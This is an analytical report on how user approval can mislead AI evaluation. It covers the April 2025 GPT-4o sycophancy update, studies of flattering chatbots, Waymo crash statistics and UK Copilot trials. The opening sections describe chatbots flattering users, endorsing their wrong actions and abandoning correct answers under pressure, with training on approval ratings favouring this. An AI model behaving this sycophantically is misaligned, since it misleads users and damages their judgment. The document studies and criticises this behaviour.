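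OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short note from 29 April, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, describes the training and testing in more detail.

### What changed in training

OpenAI updates its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and training makes the responses with higher scores more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals determine which behaviour training favours when the signals conflict.

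The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how adding a user-approval signal can favor flattery. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

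### What the tests showed

OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), safety tests and hands-on use by expert staff. The offline results generally looked good. The last step was an A/B test, which compares users randomly given the new version with users given the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

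An A/B test is a randomized trial, so it can show that the new version caused a difference, but only in the outcomes the company measures. Suppose 100,000 users try each version and each rates one reply. If 71% of the ratings are positive for the new version and 70% for the old, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. The company can be confident that users liked the new version more, but the test didn't measure which version was right more often.

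*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, return rates had become an important measure at the company. A spokesperson defended their use, saying that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

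The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed with the A/B test result. They thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively, and they opened a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI says some expert testers found the model slightly "off", though no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

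OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable numbers, and it released the update because of the numbers. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The testers were right this time, but one episode cannot show how reliable such impressions are. That would require knowing how often the same testers had objected to updates that turned out well.

### The withdrawal

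The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained on social media that ChatGPT was giving unearned praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

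The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding.

Two things may explain why the public objected so quickly to a model that A/B testers had liked. The complainers may have been a vocal minority, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports that average ratings fell after the release. Users could also compare replies online, and someone who believed a compliment from the model would find it less convincing after seeing the same praise given to a deliberately terrible idea.

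Even users who have noticed the sycophancy are divided about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined user discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concerns in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10%. ChatGPT's flattery had "deeply convinced" one user that a project would succeed, and that person would presumably have rated the chatbot highly before being disappointed.

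### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose users approve of an answer they can check when it is correct, and of an answer they cannot check when it agrees with them. If c is the share of answers they can check, then

approval = c × share correct + (1 − c) × share agreeing

Say an update reduces the share of correct answers from 80% to 70% but raises the share that agree with the user from 50% to 80%. The table shows how approval changes.

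| Share of answers users can check | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 78% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 77% | 71% |

The same update would pass an A/B test among users who check few answers and fail among those who check nearly all of them. This is a simplification, because real users also care about speed and tone, and an agreeable answer can be correct.

Return visits have a similar weakness. Users who enjoy being praised have a reason to come back the same day, while those whose problem is solved may not. OpenAI and MIT researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use was therefore a poor sign that people were doing well, although the study does not establish that it harmed them, since people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

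OpenAI did not report that the April update made more factual errors, and none of this proves that it did. But good scores on ordinary test questions would not have ruled out errors when users pushed for them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three different sets of instructions and with none. It measured the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, then on different questions where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions and rated it on five-point scales.

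| Version | Correct, plain questions | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with "objective" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first ("objective") | 53% | 82% | – |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Told to be supportive | 54% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Told to agree and validate | 54% | 9% | +0.52 |

The four versions showed no clear difference on the plain questions. Under pressure, the most agreeable version gave up nearly all its correct answers, yet people were more satisfied with it than with the objective version. They also rated the objective version as less respectful than all the others, though it was instructed to be respectful.

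The participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, so they were not rating the wrong answers in the third column. They may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its independence. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in ratings between the uninstructed version and the two flattering ones. Extra flattery may therefore stop raising ratings at some point, perhaps because the uninstructed version already flatters a lot. In a second study, with 198 people, the four versions gave feedback on emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

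### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026; preprint October 2025) examined how flattery from AI affects people's judgment and their wish to use the AI again. The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

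The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving model for eight turns.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the approving model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

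People nevertheless preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Trust in the model's competence rose by 6% to 8%, and trust in its integrity by 6% to 9%. Participants often described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". The effects persisted when researchers changed the tone of the replies or told people that a human had written them.

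These results fit the A/B test well, but they don't always show that the preferred answer was worse. A Reddit crowd had judged the person to be wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody judged the real conflicts, so some participants who felt vindicated may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition. People may have preferred approval partly because the alternative was being told off, and the disapproving model may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice.

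In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to continue with. The flattering model won 54.6% of the choices, against 33% by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

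People therefore still preferred flattery in a fairer comparison, but one of its suspected harms did not appear. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering model did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. This does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured how right people felt and whether they wanted to make amends, but it suggests that some of the earlier effect could have come from the disapproving model.

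The preference persisted with longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people had regular conversations with one of the three models or used none. People who used the flattering model consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and had stronger intentions to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it, but were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). A company that measured satisfaction over three weeks instead of one chat would still have picked the flattering model.

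### Where approval follows quality

User ratings are much better evidence when people can find out whether an answer was right. In the delegation experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people learned the correct answer after every decision, and their use of the AI systems loosely followed how often the systems were right. Programmers get similar feedback when their code crashes, as do travellers when they arrive at a museum and find it closed. Expertise can't always replace this feedback, since physicians who rated medical answers without knowing which system wrote them agreed only weakly with one another.

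Complaints may also be more informative than praise. A user can press thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it is pleasing, but OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Companies can use such reports to choose test cases. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and found 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. The test counted errors instead of measuring how much people liked the new answers.

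Some harms are too rare to show up in user feedback from a small test. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If a new version raised the rate by half, the group would include three or four more, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Some of these users might also rate the chatbot highly.

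### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models before release, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but the three-week study gives some reason to doubt that this alone would be enough.

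GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but OpenAI (2026) says it brought the old model back after some paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

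OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It officially cited declining traffic, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI had earlier credited the model with big jumps in daily users. A support group had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model for much of that time, so the cases do not show that it caused harm at a higher rate than other models. Some users also said it had helped them, including a man who said it had talked him out of suicide.

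Sycophancy had not disappeared from OpenAI's models by then. Without special instructions, the GPT-5.4-mini that Naveed and Fain tested chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where an even-handed model would average 50%. They tested a small model without ChatGPT's own instructions, so ChatGPT may behave differently. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

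Users still ask ChatGPT many questions whose answers they cannot easily check. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from November on a document that an employee had shared. According to the document, about 15% of conversations were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's behaviour team had warned that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" The company told the newspaper it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult relationship questions.

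## Robotaxis: a deployment record that counts failures

Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) leave a better record of their failures than ChatGPT does. ChatGPT users can approve of an answer without knowing whether it is right, but somebody usually notices a collision, and American operators have to report it whether or not the passenger was satisfied. If an operator also publishes how far its cars drove, researchers can calculate a collision rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

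Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Riders' loyalty is poor evidence that robotaxis are safe. By Waymo's figures, its cars are involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human-driven cars in the same places. At those rates, someone who rides ten miles a week would go about 2,900 years on average before an injury crash in a Waymo, and about 500 years in an ordinary car. No rider could notice that difference from their own trips, but the combined record of millions of trips shows it clearly.

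### Who reports the crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to roughly the level at which human drivers have to call the police. Human drivers often don't call, and about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

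A company would struggle to hide a serious crash. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo vehicle. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, presents Waymo's report to NHTSA alongside local news stories based on information from the police and fire departments. The accounts give different numbers of injured people, but if Waymo had not reported the crash, anyone comparing the news stories with the federal file would have noticed.

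The order does not require companies to report mileage, but Waymo does so voluntarily. Its crashes can therefore be expressed as a rate per mile, while court databases of false citations lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

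(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure, for example, the upper bound is about 1%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test".

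Greater uptake therefore produces evidence faster here. But that evidence comes only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety before release.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

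Testing for more frequent outcomes takes far fewer miles. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), a safety engineer's reply to the RAND report, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which Bishop thought would take about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. His proposal is sensible, but it assumes that driverless cars' crashes are not unusually deadly.

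The same rule applies to an AI tool that answers questions. If experts check 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.03%. If the tool then gives another 990,000 answers that nobody checks, the bound is still 0.03%, or up to about 300 wrong answers in the full million.

Unchecked answers give no evidence about the error rate because they leave the same record whether they are right or wrong. If people detect and report only a share d of errors, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/(n × d), where n is the number of answers. A million answers without a complaint would imply an error rate below 0.006% if users reported one error in twenty, but only below 3% if they reported one in 10,000. When nobody knows d, the absence of complaints sets no useful limit on the error rate.

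### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo's safety page compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome, up to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

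The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use a standard formula for counts of rare events and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways, where its driverless cars have covered few miles, and then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. In a hypothetical city, human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles downtown, their average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 70% of theirs downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A robotaxi fleet that crashes three times per million miles would look slightly worse than human drivers against the first figure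 and 38% better against the second.

Waymo also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment is debatable because it rests on a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

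In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos without a human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% (interval 60% to 75%) fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%.

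Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the companies wrote the accounts. As a rough check, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, close to the 159 the researchers counted, though the two sets only partly overlap. Teoh and colleagues also did not adjust upward for crashes that human drivers failed to report, so their comparison is less favourable to Waymo in that respect.

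Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The two rates were about the same in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The San Francisco reduction may be understated because the human benchmark covered the whole urban area without giving extra weight to the dense streets where crashes are more common.

### Objections to the comparison

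TechSpot notes that the earlier favourable studies, though peer-reviewed, came from Waymo. The IIHS study largely resolves that concern, and Waymo publishes the data others would need to repeat its calculations. But IIHS still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. The 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo's cars had driven less than a third of the distance the company reported, which seems very unlikely.

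Waymo also chooses where it operates. The cities in its record get little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Matching by location makes the comparison fairer for the streets Waymo uses, but it cannot show how the cars would do on an icy rural road. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the data on human mileage are too coarse to adjust for time of day.

Robotaxis often drive without anyone inside, so there are fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using driverless crashes from all operators that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the robotaxi was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

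Waymo replies that airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't explain most of the reduction in crashes.

Another objection is that the cars are not fully independent. A Waymo in a confusing situation can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. This help hardly matters to someone deciding whether to ride, because the published crash rate already includes its effect. But it makes the rate a weaker guide to what the software can do alone, since the rate measures the reliability of the software and the remote staff together and could change if the company had fewer workers per car.

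Data on deaths is still limited. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but by the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is six per 100 million miles. Human-driven vehicles in the same study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles without a fatal crash were too few to show that Waymo was even as safe as human-driven vehicles.

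Waymo has driven much further since then but says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It also cites simulations that reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful, but they cover only the kinds of crashes that human drivers already have.

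A few deaths could change the estimate considerably, and their circumstances can be complicated. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so a fatality figure calculated the same way would include a death like this one.

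A low crash rate can also coexist with a specific, repeated failure. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Waymo recalled the software and said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry a year later, covering 2,895 vehicles, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these failures would not appear in Waymo's crash rate.

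### When a company reports crashes but not miles

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, has to report its crashes, but IIHS had no usable mileage for it and so could not calculate its crash rate. The researchers judged that ten of its crashes up to 2024, none of them in driverless operation, were serious enough for a police report. If Zoox's cars had driven two million miles, their rate would be five crashes per million miles, higher than the human average in the IIHS study. At ten million miles, it would be one per million, lower than the rate for Waymo's driverless cars.

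Comparing totals between companies could be misleading. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 such crashes in driverless operation, compared with Waymo's 64. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its total is lower partly because it operated for less time, and the federal data don't include how far its cars had driven.

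Jang partly worked around the missing mileage by using the number of times a car was struck from behind as a substitute. This assumes that being struck depends mostly on how much a car is on the road. Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often, because an ordinary two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. Robotaxis were the striking car only 0.12 times as often as they were the struck car (interval 0.05 to 0.23).

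This suggests that they rarely run into the car ahead, but it does not give a crash rate. Abrupt braking by robotaxis would also improve the ratio if it led other drivers to hit them more often, though Jang found no sign of this in the data. Waymo accounts for most of the driverless crashes, and without it the interval widens to between 0 and 0.45. A good industry-wide result is therefore weak evidence about Zoox.

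### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have long had rules for when past operation can count as evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls, allows a component to qualify as "proven in use". The manufacturer has to show from operating records, not just large sales, that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely.

The records have to cover a specific version of the component, used under conditions the same as or close to those of the new application. A reliable system also has to detect and record failures. If the version or the conditions differ, engineers have to analyse whether the difference could matter, and may need further tests.

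The amount of experience needed depends on how reliable the component has to be. If a shutdown system may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed, its makers would want about 300 recorded demands without a failure, using the rule of three. For a limit of one in 1,000, they would want about 3,000.

Waymo's record meets the requirement for recorded failures well, at least for crashes. It also meets the requirement for similar conditions, as long as the cars stay on the kinds of roads they have already driven. But Waymo combines miles from many software and hardware releases, so the record does not describe one unchanged version. The company responds that combining miles this way is normal in vehicle safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it tests every release before deployment.

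Those tests are important because a bad release can take a long time to show up in the road record. At Waymo's current rate, a new version would average about 1.3 injury crashes in its first two million miles. A version twice as dangerous would average about 2.7, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Its two million miles would also barely change an average taken over 271 million.

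Language models that companies update frequently violate the version condition more severely. A company can change the model behind a product while keeping the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT before that update, but their experience did not guarantee that the new version would avoid flattery. The free version of ChatGPT also got worse at legal citations when its default model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Changes to the system prompt, memory or search tools can also alter the answers, even if the model stays the same.

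Some companies let developers keep using a dated version of a model, which helps with this condition, but the conditions of use can still differ. A chatbot that has answered a million questions about cooking has not been proven in use for questions about drug doses, and connecting it to a hospital's patient records would change its use again. A developer who keeps the same model, instructions and narrow task could come much closer to meeting the standard.

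For most chatbots, however, recording failures would still be the hardest requirement to meet. Nobody has to report a wrong answer to a regulator, and the person who receives it may never find out it was wrong. A company can log every conversation and still not know how many answers were wrong, so it would need experts to check a random sample from each version.

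## Adoption and self-report figures in government

Robotaxi operators can count crashes and miles, but a government office has no record of how long a briefing would have taken to write without AI. So the British government mostly asked its staff whether AI was helping them. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams that can search any document its user has permission to open.

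### The 26-minute estimate

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial that gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in twelve organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them (about 36%) answered a survey.

Respondents chose a range for how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers replaced each range with its midpoint, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. They did not time anyone's work, and they had no comparison group.

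Counting "more than an hour" as exactly 60 minutes would make the average slightly too low if everyone had estimated correctly. But respondents were probably keener users than non-respondents. About a fifth of licence holders had not used Copilot in the previous 30 days, according to the usage logs, whereas only 2% of respondents said they had not used it at all. The average for all 20,000 would be about 18 minutes if non-respondents saved half as much time as respondents, and 9 minutes if they saved none.

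Respondents rated their satisfaction at 7.7 out of 10, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot. They reported the largest savings on drafting documents (24 minutes), followed by presentations (19 minutes), and much less on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings (9 minutes). The least satisfied professions also reported saving the least time. This only weakly confirms the savings, because the same people gave both answers on the same form, and a general liking for the tool could have raised both.

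### What one department checked

One of the twelve organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also evaluated its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Analysts asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, interviewed some of them, and watched 11 people do set tasks with or without Copilot.

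The analysts received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Of these respondents, 72% were satisfied with Copilot, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and 19% did not answer. Randomly chosen users were about as satisfied as volunteers. However, only about 54 of them returned a diary, and their response rate was roughly half that of the volunteers, so those who disliked Copilot or never opened it may be missing from the results.

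For each use, people recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts then corrected for work that Copilot had created. If an official spent half an hour generating an image that would have taken two hours by hand, the apparent saving was an hour and a half. But if she would never have made the image without Copilot, or did not use the result, the analysts counted a loss of half an hour.

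This correction made little difference to the average time saved on drafting documents, which fell from 1.5 hours to 1.3. It reduced the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on images into a half-hour loss.

Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of uses, then dividing by 300 people and five working days, gives about 25 minutes per person per day. This nearly matches the cross-government figure, so users reported similar savings in both evaluations. Only the department also watched people work.

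| Task | Accuracy (1 to 5), with / without Copilot | Quality (1 to 5), with / without Copilot | Minutes taken, with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 10:47 / 18:30 |

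An analyst scored the work without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports much faster and better, but they were slower and less accurate at analysing data, a task on which diary keepers had reported saving time. They also finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner but made far more errors, so the slides would have counted as a success in a survey that covered only time saved.

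Each average in the table comes from only two or three people, so one unusually skilled or careless participant could have changed any row. The department advises caution with these results, but also concludes that bias in the diaries was small because the two show similar trends. The mismatch on data analysis and slides makes that conclusion hard to accept.

The evaluation did not find robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This does not show that productivity stayed the same. The department consulted only six colleagues without Copilot, and it says that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on productivity.

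The users could not fully judge accuracy either. When asked whether they had come across false information presented as fact, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% did not know. Someone who answered no may have received only correct answers or missed the wrong ones.

Uptake figures depend on how active use is defined. The Government Digital Service counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in 30 days as an active user, and reported a peak of 83%. The Department for Business and Trade found that 64% of its licence holders used Copilot in an average week and 30% on an average working day. Differences between the departments could explain some of the gap, but a longer window also counts more occasional users.

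### How ministers used the figure

The government published the 26-minute figure on 2 June 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that AI tools "are saving civil servants time every day", according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. A more careful written statement to Parliament the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), called for benefits tracking and further study of the groups that saved the most and least time.

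Some of that care was missing from a parliamentary answer that December, in which Narayan (2025, *Public Sector*), a minister in the technology department, wrote that "tools like Microsoft Copilot save an average of 26 minutes" per person per day. In the same sentence, he wrote that engineers testing AI coding assistants had "reported" saving 56 minutes. Both trials relied on self-reports, but a reader would think only the second did. Narayan also extended a result about one product to "tools like" it.

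Microsoft had a commercial reason to overstate the result, but its *What Happens When You Give 20,000 People Copilot* describes the trial more accurately, as a "user perception study".

In March 2026, the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked the Cabinet Office how it had calculated the "curiously specific" saving of 26 minutes. In his letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he presumed that the data were self-reported and might not represent the time people actually saved. He also asked whether any savings would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and security. The cross-government report had explained the calculation nine months earlier, but did not compare the benefits with the costs.

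### Later evaluations

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also took part in the cross-government trial, and later surveyed its Copilot users (1,716 replies) and similar staff without licences (2,535 replies). *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day (interval 17 to 22). It also reports that, on a seven-point scale, users were 0.56 points more satisfied with their jobs and 0.49 points more satisfied with the quality of their work.

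A comparison group is an improvement, but the 19-minute figure depends heavily on adjusting for people's interest in AI. Without any adjustment, the estimated saving was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar differences raised it only to 11, and also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19.

The department argues that people who are keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, so an unadjusted comparison hides part of the benefit. This is possible, and the analysts chose the full set of adjustments before collecting the data. But they measured interest in AI after users had worked with Copilot for months, and using Copilot may have changed that interest. The department acknowledges that adjusting for something the tool has changed can distort the estimate of the tool's effect.

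The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret as a daily total. The analysts calculated it by averaging the estimated savings for eight routine tasks, which ranged from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, or more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them even one hour a day.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random in a later trial. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, users saved 2% to 3% of their working week, or about 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. HMRC adjusted its estimate for uneven use and for the kind of people who answer surveys.

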